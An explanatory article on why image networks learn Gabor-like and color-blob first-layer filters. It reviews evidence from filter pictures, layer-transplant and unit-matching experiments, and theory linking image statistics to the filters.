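# Universality of Gabor-like first-layer features in image networks

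## What first-layer filters look like and how widely the same kinds appear

An image network is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture as input and computes something from them, such as a label for the object shown. Its weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Networks trained on photographs tend to develop the same two kinds of pattern in their first layer, which works directly on the pixels. Some are striped edge detectors that resemble a mathematical curve called the Gabor function, and others are blobs that respond to one color against another. Researchers have seen these patterns in networks that differ in design, training photographs and purpose.

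The recurrence of Gabor-like first-layer filters bears on the broader universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features, and the connections between them, form in different models and tasks. If the hypothesis is true, understanding one network helps us understand others. The first layer is the easiest place to check because we can display its weights directly as images.

### Convolution and the Gabor function

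A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, or filters, over the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, the one-dimensional filter (−1, 0, 1) fits in four positions on the row of pixels 0 0 0 1 1 1, which is dark on the left and bright on the right. Over 0 0 0 it gives 0, over 0 0 1 and 0 1 1 it gives 1, and over 1 1 1 it gives 0 because the −1 and the +1 cancel. The output is 0 1 1 0, so the filter responds only at the edge. On the reversed row, 1 1 1 0 0 0, the output is 0 −1 −1 0. Many networks then set negative values to zero, and those networks need another filter with the signs flipped to detect edges that run from bright to dark.

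The Sobel kernel, a hand-designed edge detector that predates learned filters, extends the same idea to two dimensions. Its rows are (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses it to show what a trained first-layer filter does. Each filter produces one grid of outputs, called a channel, so a layer has as many channels as filters.

A color image has three values per pixel, so an 11×11 first-layer filter has 11×11×3 weights and can be shown as a small color picture. This picture is also the pattern that drives the filter hardest among all image patches of equal overall strength, because a sum of products is largest when the two patterns line up. Deeper filters lack both properties. For example, a second-layer filter that takes 64 channels as input has 64 weights at each position, none of them for red, green or blue, and its inputs have already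 passed through a step that discards negative values, so printing its weights does not show what it responds to in an image.

The Gabor function is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/ℓ + φ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. Here x and y are the position measured from the filter's center, and x′ and y′ are the same position in rotated coordinates. Five parameters set the shape:

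- θ, the orientation, is the direction in which brightness oscillates. The stripes run at right angles to it.
- ℓ, the wavelength, is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next. A short wavelength means a high spatial frequency.
- φ, the phase, shifts the stripes under the envelope. At φ = 0 a bright stripe sits in the middle with dark ones on either side, which suits a thin line; at φ = π/2 one side is bright and the other dark, which suits an edge.
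- σ, the envelope width, sets how quickly the pattern fades.
- γ, the aspect ratio, stretches the envelope. At γ = 1 it is round, and at γ = 0.5 it is twice as long along the stripes as across them.

Some versions of the Gabor function leave out the aspect ratio γ. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) uses a round envelope, for instance with σ = 2.201 and a wavelength of 5.66 pixels. It also notes that the function was used to model simple cells, a well-studied type of neuron in the visual cortex. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) uses an aspect ratio of 0.5 and two to four visible oscillations, based on physiological measurements of early visual cortex.

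A filter's size limits the patterns that can be recognized in it. At a wavelength of 5.66 pixels, an 11×11 filter holds nearly two cycles, while a 3×3 filter holds about half of one. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) notes that leading convolutional networks now use 3×3 or 5×5 filters. Filters that small can hold a line or an edge but hardly a series of stripes, so most of the convincing pictures of Gabor-like filters come from networks with large first-layer filters.

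### AlexNet and the 2014 remark

The best-known of those pictures shows the first layer of AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They trained it on 1.2 million of ImageNet's labeled photographs to tell 1,000 categories apart. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11×11×3 weights. Many are striped, at various orientations and frequencies. Others are colored blobs, which the textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* describes as color-opponent, meaning they have positive weights for one color and negative weights for another.

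AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, each holding 48 of the first-layer filters, with limited connections between the halves. The filters on one processor came out largely indifferent to color, and those on the other largely color-specific. AlexNet's designers reported that this division appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although the two processors might swap roles. This can serve as early evidence of repeatability, but only in how the two kinds of filter divided between the processors. The designers did not report that a particular filter, such as one with diagonal stripes five pixels apart, came back in each run.

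Two years later, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues generalized the observation in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They wrote that networks trained on images "all tend to learn" first-layer features that resemble Gabor filters or color blobs. They cited three quite different training objectives: classifying labeled images, modeling the probability of images without labels, and learning to represent images with few active units. They described the pattern as so common that any other result on natural images raised suspicion of badly chosen training settings or a software bug.

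That last remark is some evidence, since it reflects the experience of people who trained many networks, but it should be treated with caution. It also describes a selection effect in what gets published, because a researcher who takes an odd-looking first layer for a bug will change the settings and retrain, and the odd-looking network is never reported. Yosinski and colleagues offered the remark as motivation for their paper, without counting networks or defining what qualifies as Gabor-like.

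Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) measured the resemblance in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*. They trained a network with 11 convolutional layers on grayscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32×32 pixels, and fitted a Gabor function to each of 64 first-layer filters of 7×7 pixels. The 48 best-fitting filters had an average correlation of 92.61% with their fitted functions. That average excludes the other 16, and Bertoni and colleagues noted that some filters had more complex shapes. Their network also had a single learned filter before this layer, which imitates an earlier stage of the visual system. When they removed it, smooth blobs without stripes appeared among the striped filters. The Gabor function is flexible, since its position, orientation, widths, wavelength, phase and strength can all be adjusted to fit just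 49 weights. Fitting it to untrained filters would have shown how much of the 92.61% comes from that flexibility. Even so, such a close fit for three quarters of the layer is better evidence than judging the resemblance by eye.

### Exceptions among networks trained on photographs

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 do not always learn Gabor-like first-layer filters. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared four learning rules in the same small network with three convolutional layers. Backpropagation, the usual method, works out how much each weight contributed to the error. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights, predictive coding reduces local prediction errors, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity adjusts weights by the order in which simulated neurons fire. Under all four rules, the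 first-layer filters were color-opponent patches with no oriented stripes.

Leutenegger also scored each filter by dividing the highest peak in its frequency spectrum by the spectrum's mean. This ratio should be large for a clean stripe pattern.

| Learning rule | Gabor score (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.99 ± 0.52 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.82 ± 0.36 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 1.79 ± 0.47 |
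| Predictive coding | 1.73 ± 0.45 |
| None (untrained) | 1.73 ± 0.45 |

The differences are small compared with the spread within each row. Leutenegger calls the score a coarse proxy, and a later revision of the paper withdrew confidence in its main result about the visual cortex without re-testing the filter analysis. Perhaps more tellingly, the untrained filters also looked like color-opponent patches, so it may be impossible to tell learned color structure from random weights by eye in filters this simple.

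Leutenegger attributes the lack of striped filters to CIFAR-10, but Bertoni and colleagues found striped filters in a network trained on the same dataset. Their network was deeper and learned from grayscale images. It also had 40,000 training images, compared with Leutenegger's 8,000, and made up to 400 passes through the data, compared with 40. Any of these differences could matter, and the two studies don't show which ones do. Too little training or capacity seems a more likely explanation for the small network's result than the small size of the photographs, though neither study establishes this.

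An exception on ImageNet itself is harder to explain away. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an ordinary ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, and found noisy high-frequency patterns in its first layer. They then trained the same design to imitate the outputs of a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. This copy acquired smooth color-opponent and Gabor-like filters. Neighboring weights in its filters correlated at 0.575, against 0.391 in the ordinary network. Yet the copy classified only 53.5% of test images correctly, while the ordinary network classified 73.9% correctly. The smoothness of first-layer filters is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a network has a bug or how well it performs. Kihara and colleagues also stretched each filter to the full range of brightness in their pictures,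 which makes a filter with negligible weights look as vivid as a strong one, so some of the visible noise may come from filters that contribute little.

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and multiply each patch by the same table of weights, which amounts to a convolution with filters as large as the patch. The original paper, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), shows the principal components of these filters, meaning the patterns that account for most of the variation among them, and likens them to basis functions for the fine structure of a patch. A survey, *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), compares 28 such components with AlexNet's 96 filters and finds oriented structure that spreads over more of the patch. But neither picture shows that transformers learn Gabor filters, because a principal component combines many filters and can be striped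 even when no single filter is.

Training also seems to affect the filters. Nordström et al. (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, remark that the patch filters of two well-known vision transformers look qualitatively different: DINOv2, trained without labels, has more high-frequency patterns, and DeiT III, trained with labels, has clearer ones. This is a passing comment on two models, but it is in some tension with the idea that the training objective makes no difference.

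Two other designs that begin with patches show that patch size alone does not determine whether Gabor-like filters appear. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) describes a network with neither ordinary convolutions nor transformer attention. At every model size tried, patches of 32×32 pixels led to Gabor-like, low-frequency filters, while patches of 16×16 led to mostly high-frequency filters without clear structure. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) describes a network that uses convolutions after the patch step. Its filters included Gabor-like patterns and color blobs at patch sizes of both 14 and 7. The set at size 7 looked like a shrunken copy of the set at 14, though some of its filters looked like noise. For transformers themselves, the published evidence is limited to a few pictures of components, with no fit like the one Bertoni and colleagues made.

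### Medical and synthetic images

Yosinski and colleagues limited their remark about bugs to natural images, and the pattern can fail on other kinds. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect eye disease in about 250,000 photographs of the retina. A small convolutional network with 7×7 filters learned no visible Gabor filters when it started from random weights. When it started from ImageNet weights, training on retinas erased some of its Gabor filters. The two versions performed almost equally well, scoring 95.7% from the random start and 95.8% from ImageNet weights, where 50% is chance. A much larger network, ResNet-50, lacked Gabor filters for a different reason. Its first layer hardly changed during training, so its filters still looked mostly like the random values they started with.

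*Critical Assessment of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) reports that filters also changed only slightly during training in networks that outline structures in medical scans. The fully trained filters looked random, although the features computed with such filters did not.

The cleanest contrast comes from *Neural Dataset Generality* (Venkatesan, Gattupalli and Li, 2016), which trained one network design twice from random weights. The network learned structured shape detectors from the object photographs in Caltech-101, but what looked like unstructured blobs and detectors of dark colors from frames of colonoscopy videos. The medical task was to judge whether a frame was clear enough for diagnosis, which often depends on glare and reflections, so brightness detectors make sense. The images, the task and the amount of data all changed while the design stayed fixed,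 so any of those three changes could explain the difference.

Networks trained on synthetic images have been studied less. *Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021) compares the first-layer filters of a ResNet-50 trained on computer-generated fractals with those of networks trained on ImageNet and on photographs of places, and finds them plainly different. The comparison is by eye, with no measurement of how the filters differ.

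### Four claims about agreement

The claim that networks "learn the same features" can mean four things, and pictures of filters are direct evidence about only one of them, that networks learn the same kinds of filter. The pictures are evidence that convolutional networks strongly tend to do this when they have large first-layer filters and are trained at length on many photographs, but not all networks trained on photographs do.

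A stricter claim is that networks learn the same individual filters, so that each filter in one network has a counterpart in another with the same orientation, wavelength, phase and color. Two layers can both be full of striped filters and still differ in all of these properties. Testing the claim requires matching, which pairs units across networks by how closely their responses agree over many images. Filters come in arbitrary order, so they can't be paired by position, and comparing two sets of 96 by eye is a poor substitute for matching.

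Networks might also share an overall sensitivity to spatial frequencies without sharing filters. Suppose one network has a filter with horizontal stripes and another with vertical stripes, and their responses to an image patch are a and b. A second network's filters are the sum and difference of these two, each divided by √2, and look like plaids. Their responses are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, whose squares also add up to a² + b², so the total squared response is the same for every patch, though no filter in one network resembles a filter in the other. Pictures of filters can therefore mislead in both directions, and testing the claim requires a measurement over the whole set of filters.

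The remaining claim is generality, which Yosinski and colleagues define as the extent to which features learned on one task can be used for another. They inferred that first-layer features are general because the same patterns keep appearing, then tested this by transplanting layers between networks. Features can be general even if two networks learn different filters, since each network might still perform well with the other's. We also can't judge generality from how filters look, because filters that look like noise may work well on a new task.

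## Experiments that transplant or match features between trained networks

### Transplanting layers

To measure generality, Yosinski and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two tasks, A and B, each with 500 categories and about 645,000 photographs. They trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on each task. They copied the first n layers of the network trained on A into a new network and froze them, so further training could not change them. They gave the remaining layers random weights and trained them on B. They repeated this for every n from 1 to 7. If the new network does as well on B as a network trained entirely on B, the first n layers are general, at least between these two tasks.

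Copying layers can also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the task. Neighboring layers adapt to each other during training, and newly initialized upper layers may not recover that fit. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first n layers of the network trained on B, froze them and retrained the rest on B. Because the task is unchanged, any accuracy lost in the control must come from splitting the network.

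The networks trained entirely on one half of ImageNet classified 62.5% of test images correctly. With one or two copied layers, the control did equally well, and networks with layers copied from the other task did almost as well. Transferring three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and transferring four to seven reduced it more. The control also lost accuracy with three to six copied layers, most at four and five, so up to layer 5 most of the transfer loss came from cutting the network between layers. With six or seven copied layers, the control had nearly recovered, so most of the transfer loss came from features being specific to task A.

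A random split puts similar categories on both sides. For example, each half gets six or seven of ImageNet's 13 kinds of cat. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split between 551 categories of man-made things and 449 of natural ones. By layer 7, the deepest they transplanted, transfer lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points between random halves and by 25 between man-made and natural things.

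Yosinski and colleagues also froze the first n layers at random, untrained weights. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers, and to near chance with three or more. Without this test, the near-perfect transfer of layer 1 might have meant only that the choice of first-layer filters doesn't matter. Jarrett and colleagues had earlier found random filters almost as good as learned ones, but in smaller networks and on the much smaller Caltech-101 dataset. Yosinski and colleagues acknowledged that better-chosen random weights might reduce accuracy less in their network.

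The networks trained on A and B could have learned different filters and still shown near-perfect transfer, because the layers above the transplant learn to use any adequate set of filters they receive. In the earlier example of stripes and plaids, a retrained second layer can recover the stripe responses by adding and subtracting the plaid responses, as long as the first layer also has sign-flipped copies of the plaids, so that setting negative values to zero loses nothing. Both halves of ImageNet are also everyday photographs, and all the networks had the same design, so the result is narrower than "first-layer features are general" suggests.

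In a depthwise-separable network, each small spatial filter slides over a single channel, and a separate step mixes the channels. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, froze spatial filters from such networks and found that they worked well on other datasets, even when they came from deep layers. This finding challenges the idea that filters become more specific with depth. It need not contradict the 2014 result of Yosinski and colleagues, who moved whole layers, including the weights that combine channels. The specialization may lie in those weights.

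In a follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) reported that the thousands of spatial filters in these networks are mostly copies of eight patterns, differing only in scale and a constant offset. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes a test of eight idealized filters, which take differences of a smoothed image. A reduced version of the ConvNeXt network that used only these filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its own. This suggests that a network can work without the fine detail of the filters it would have learned. Because the idealized filters imitate learned ones, the test does not show that any simple set would work equally well.

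### Matching individual units

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) examined whether separately trained networks learn the same individual filters. They trained four AlexNet-style networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights, without the division between two graphics processors that had sorted AlexNet's filters by color. The four networks had nearly identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then ran ImageNet's validation images through them and correlated the responses of every unit in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another. For two first layers of 96 units, this gives a 96×96 table of correlations.

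There are two ways to pair units from such a table. Suppose one network has units A and B, and the other has X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Free pairing matches each unit with its most correlated partner, even if another unit already has that partner. A and B both pair with X, and the average correlation is 0.85. One-to-one pairing uses each partner once and maximizes the total correlation. It pairs A with X and B with Y, for a total of 1.2, because the alternative totals 1.0. B's correlation with Y is 0.3, so the average drops to 0.6. The second network still has a unit similar to B, but that unit is X, which is already paired with A. Li and colleagues suspected that this happens in real networks, for instance when one uses six units to represent faces and another uses five.

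Free pairing has its own flaw, because the score depends on which layer we start from. If we find partners for X and Y instead, X gets A at 0.9 and Y gets B at 0.3, for an average of 0.6 rather than 0.85. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a score that is the same in both directions. It equals the one-to-one average when the layers have the same size and also works when their sizes differ.

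Both methods paired most first-layer units in the AlexNet-style networks with the same partner. The correlations under free pairing ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in layer 1, 37% in layer 2, 63% in layer 3, 92% in layer 4 and 75% in layer 5. Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, and seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

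A correlation threshold of 0.5 can both overcount and undercount the first-layer filters that recur from run to run, so the 83% figure does not establish how many do. At that threshold, one unit's response accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's, so loosely similar units can count as matches. The threshold can also miss similar filters. If two striped filters have the same orientation and wavelength but their phases differ by a quarter of a cycle, one response follows a cosine and the other a sine as they slide across regular stripes, and the correlation is close to zero. A unit with no partner may therefore still be an ordinary striped filter.

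Li and colleagues next tested whether several units in one network could together predict a unit in another network that had no single match. They predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, a good compromise between accuracy and simplicity used an average of 4.7 units per prediction and gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. Second-layer predictions used an average of 2.5 units. They concluded that small groups of units in different networks span similar subspaces, meaning that weighted sums of one group can reproduce the responses of the other, even though the individual filters differ. They showed examples in which four units in one network corresponded to four in the other.

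But the overlap was far from complete. Under the heaviest penalty, which presumably removed nearly all the weights, the first-layer error was 0.517. If removing every weight would give roughly the same error, then even the prediction without a penalty left about a third of that error. Predictions for layers 3 to 5 were poor with or without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not fully explain why, so the cause may be the fitting rather than the networks.

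### Comparing whole layers

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers without pairing units. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of one layer's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the similarity score is based on all these correlations. This method would count the stripes and plaids as identical. Morcos and colleagues gave more weight to the sums that account for more of a layer's output, because trained layers also contain unnecessary variation.

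Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) describes two groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with the correct labels and the other with randomly shuffled labels. All five networks in the second group saw the same shuffled labels, so within each group the networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training images. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing the training images, whereas one trained with correct labels can generalize to new images.

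In the earliest layers, all the networks were equally similar, whether they memorized or generalized. In later layers, the generalizing networks were more similar to each other than the memorizing ones were. A memorizing network differed about as much from another memorizing network as from a generalizing one. Morcos and colleagues suggested that the earliest layers hold features such as edge detectors, which a network needs regardless of the labels. That fits the result, but canonical correlation cannot show whether the networks had the same individual edge detectors.

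*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the weights. It compares the covariance of each layer's weights, which captures the directions in which the layer's filters vary. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels were highly similar up to layer 5. Networks trained on different datasets of natural images also had similar encodings over a range of layers, but the similarity gradually vanished in deeper layers.

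### Later comparisons across designs

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated the matching experiment with four newer convolutional networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They trained each design from two seeds and scored the agreement between layers in three ways. The strictest score allows only one-to-one pairing of units, the Procrustes score allows any rotation or reflection of a layer's responses, and the loosest allows any linear transformation. On all three, agreement was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Networks of different designs followed the same trend, and their layers corresponded best at similar relative depths. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which reviews such comparisons, reports that early layers tend to match early layers, and late layers late ones.

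Kapoor and colleagues also added a test of whether the individual units matter. They applied a random rotation to one network's responses, which turns every unit into a mixture of all the units in its layer but preserves the information they carry together. They then paired the units again. If networks shared only subspaces, and divided them among units arbitrarily, the rotation would make no difference. These are the one-to-one scores for the networks trained on ImageNet:

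| Network | Highest score of any layer | Highest after rotation | Lowest score of any layer | Lowest after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.721 | 0.581 | 0.202 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.791 | 0.739 | 0.225 | 0.143 |
| VGG-16 | 0.746 | 0.599 | 0.288 | 0.181 |
| VGG-19 | 0.799 | 0.562 | 0.292 | 0.171 |

The rotation lowered the scores, so the networks agree on individual units to some extent. This drop is better evidence than the scores of 0.7 to 0.8 alone, because even randomly mixed units averaged at least 0.56 in each network's best layer, perhaps because many early units respond partly to the same things, such as local brightness. A threshold of 0.5, like the one Li and colleagues used, may therefore count many pairs that are not the same filter. The evidence was weaker on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, where the highest score for ResNet-50 was 0.828 both before and after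 rotation, and rotation slightly raised the score in at least one layer.

The looser scores are even weaker evidence about learning in the first layers. Kapoor and colleagues found that Procrustes agreement in the earliest convolutional layers changed little during training, and sometimes fell. They explain that these layers are easy to align because they compute nearly linear functions of the image even with random weights. High similarity between early layers, including the kind Morcos and colleagues measured, may therefore be due less to learning than it seems. Early-layer agreement did stay about the same on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes, while later layers diverged.

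Kapoor and colleagues measured each channel only at the center of the image, so features that sit in slightly different places in two networks would look less alike than they are. Using a randomly chosen position instead gave much the same results, but this doesn't remove the problem, because both networks still have to respond at the same place.

The pattern also held for a pair of ResNet-50 networks trained without labels, where rotation cut the average one-to-one score by about 15%. In vision transformers, agreement between seeds again fell with depth, but rotation made no measurable difference to the one-to-one scores. Kapoor and colleagues examined the vector that collects information about the whole image, not the patch filters, so we can't tell from this result whether two transformers learn the same patch filters.

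A likely reason for the difference is that many convolutional networks set negative responses to zero, while the transformers used a smoother function that lets some negative values through. The only rotations or reflections that keep every possible set of nonnegative responses nonnegative are those that reorder the units, so setting negative values to zero ties features to particular units. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved a related result for a simplified model of data. If responses cannot be negative and the network keeps them as small as possible, each unit of the best classifier encodes exactly one underlying variable. The proof assumes equal numbers of units and variables, which we have no particular reason to expect in the first layer of an image network.

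One-to-one scores are also distorted when some units have no true counterpart, because the method pairs them anyway. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, developed a version that can leave units unpaired. They compared a simulated layer of 100 units with two candidates. The first had counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 units of noise. The second had 100 units, of which 80 matched. Forced pairing scored the first candidate lower than the second (0.339 against 0.415), although the first contained a counterpart of every original unit. Partial pairing scored the first higher (0.715 against 0.645).

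They then applied the method to two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. For units in the best-matched and worst-matched tenths, they generated the images that excite each unit most. These images were nearly identical for well-matched pairs and clearly different for poorly matched ones. Rotation lowered the scores even among the best-matched units. So some units recur almost exactly across runs, while others in the same network seem to have no single counterpart.

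Units that have no match in another network may still share features with that network's units. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) start from the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units, so that single units help represent several features. Two networks could then have the same features but combine them differently in their units, and matching unit by unit would underestimate how much they share.

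## How image statistics and training produce the filters

### The energy profile

We can also compare two first layers without pairing or transplanting filters, by measuring how strongly each whole set responds to each spatial frequency. Chowers and Weiss (2023), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, made this comparison and then derived a formula for the result. They cut filter-sized patches from the training images and computed the patches' principal components u₁, u₂ and so on. In natural images these components are roughly sinusoids, each with its own spatial frequency. For K filters w₁ to w_K, the energy profile is the list of values e_i defined by

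e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)²

The product w_k · u_i is the response of filter k to component i, so e_i measures how sensitive the whole set is to that component. A color filter of 3×3 pixels has 27 weights, so its profile has 27 values. Chowers and Weiss scored the similarity of two layers by the correlation between their profiles. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a set of face photographs:

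| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 from different seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG-11 with true and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG-11 after training and at the start | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The starting weights are about equally sensitive to all frequencies, but the trained layers are most sensitive to intermediate ones. Any two curves that peak in the middle will correlate to some extent, so the 0.80 correlation between designs is weaker evidence than it may seem. The agreement between seeds is too close to explain that way.

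The random-label result is the most surprising, because a network can only memorize random labels, yet it still learned nearly the same profile. Sensitivity to intermediate frequencies would make more sense in a network that learns to recognize objects, since high frequencies are often noisy and low ones depend on the lighting. Similarly, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* reports that when a VGG-11 with 7×7 filters was trained on ImageNet with random labels, the main patterns of variation among its spatial filters were slightly distorted versions of the usual ones. This is only indirect support, because those patterns were common to layer 2 and above, while the first layer behaved differently.

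Gabor filters can have the same energy profile as other sets of filters, because a rotation like the one that turned stripes into plaids leaves every e_i unchanged. If we replaced a layer of Gabor filters with sinusoids that fill the whole patch and scaled each one suitably, the profile would be exactly the same. The high correlations are therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' failure to match 17% of first-layer units.

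### A formula for linear networks

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analyzed a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters, averages each filter's responses over the image and adds up the averages, without setting negative values to zero. They assumed that the labels are uncorrelated with each principal component and that the patches within an image are uncorrelated with each other. If training starts from very small weights and takes t steps of gradient descent with step size η, the profile is

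e_i ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t) / λ_i

where λ_i² is the variance of the patches along component i. Natural images have large variances at low frequencies and small ones at high frequencies.

The formula follows from three facts:

- The weight that best fits the labels along component i is b_i/λ_i², where b_i is the covariance between that component and the labels.
- Each training step closes a fraction ηλ_i² of the remaining gap to that best weight. After t steps, the network has closed a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t of the original gap.
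- Even when labels have no real relation to the images, b_i is not exactly zero in a finite dataset. Its typical size by chance is proportional to λ_i, so the best weight is proportional to λ_i/λ_i², or 1/λ_i.

For example, take η = 0.5 and three components with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01:

| Training steps | λ² = 1 | λ² = 0.1 | λ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.49 |
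| 100 | 1.00 | 3.14 | 3.94 |
| Limit | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |

The filters are most sensitive to the strongest component at first. After 10 steps they are most sensitive to the middle one, which gives the peak at intermediate frequencies, and eventually to the weakest. In the limit, sensitivity is inversely proportional to λ_i, so the filters respond with equal variance to every component, which is called whitening. Real training stops when only the stronger components have reached their limiting sensitivity, so the whitening is partial. The early steps favor smooth patterns, which may be why Leutenegger found color patches without stripes in a small, briefly trained network, although that study did not measure an energy profile.

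Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with real, nonlinear networks by choosing the value of t that fitted best. The average correlation was 0.94 for CIFAR-10, 0.96 for CelebA and 0.90 for five networks trained on ImageNet, compared with about 0.1 for random starting weights. Because t sets where the peak falls, choosing it makes a good fit easier. They also tested whitening more directly, by correlating a layer's responses at one place in the image with its responses 10 pixels away. Complete whitening would bring this correlation to zero. It was above 0.5 for the raw colors and for random filters, but only about 0.2 for learned filters.

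Chowers and Weiss also ran two experiments that changed the data. In the first, they amplified one principal component in every patch, and the learned profile changed as the formula predicted from the new variance. In the second, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in one component, divided them into ten equal groups and used the group numbers as labels. The correlation between profiles learned from these labels and from random labels dropped to about zero. Labels can therefore shape the first layer, but ordinary object categories have little effect on the profile because they are nearly uncorrelated with the energy in any one component.

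The theorem concerns the signed response to a component. A striped component's positive and negative responses largely cancel when the network averages them over an image, so the theorem does not itself predict the second result. A linear network could hardly learn these energy labels, so the experiment is evidence about nonlinear networks rather than a test of the formula.

A more basic limitation of the linear model is that it accounts for the filters' overall profile but not for their different orientations and positions. Its output depends only on the average of its filters, so each training step changes every filter by the same amount.

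### Why filters have a confined place

The variances λ_i² help explain which waves a layer responds to, but they cannot explain the Gabor function's envelope, which confines a filter to one part of the patch, because they reflect only second-order statistics, the correlations between pairs of pixels. If a set of responses is white, any rotation of it is also white, so whitening does not favor small, confined filters over sinusoids that span the patch. Edges depend on higher-order statistics, which describe how the waves in an image line up. Second-order statistics determine the strength of each frequency, while the phases contain the higher-order statistics (Loxley, 2013, *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*).

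Two methods from the 1990s use higher-order statistics to learn Gabor-like filters without labels. The first is sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996. It represents each image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns and looks for patterns that need only a few large weights per patch. In Loxley's version, training minimizes

½ Σ (image − reconstruction)² + λ Σ log(1 + a²)

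where the a's are the weights and λ, which is unrelated to the λ_i above, sets the price of using them. The method alternates between finding the best weights for the current patterns and adjusting the patterns to reduce the remaining error. On whitened photographs, the resulting patterns are oriented, confined to one place and selective for a band of frequencies.

Loxley also used sparse coding to adjust the parameters of Gabor functions directly. Learning changed their size, aspect ratio and spatial frequency most, and adjusting orientation and phase didn't seem to help. If the same is true of image networks, two training runs should produce filters with similar sizes and frequencies, but not necessarily the same orientations and phases. This would help explain why networks share kinds of filter more than individual filters.

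The second method is independent component analysis, which Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied to natural images in 1997. It whitens the patches and then searches for filters whose responses are as far from Gaussian as possible. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which for responses s with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of s⁴, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian. Suppose a filter's response is 0 in 90% of patches and √10 or −√10, equally often, in the rest. The variance is 1 and the average of s⁴ is 10, so the excess kurtosis is 7. An edge detector behaves somewhat like this, since most patches contain no edge at the right place and angle.

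Something similar may happen when networks learn to classify photographs. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) tracked the first-layer responses of three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of these responses was near zero at first and rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In AlexNet, rough Gabor filters appeared during that rise and sharpened afterwards. The timing suggests a link but does not show that non-Gaussian structure caused the filters to form.

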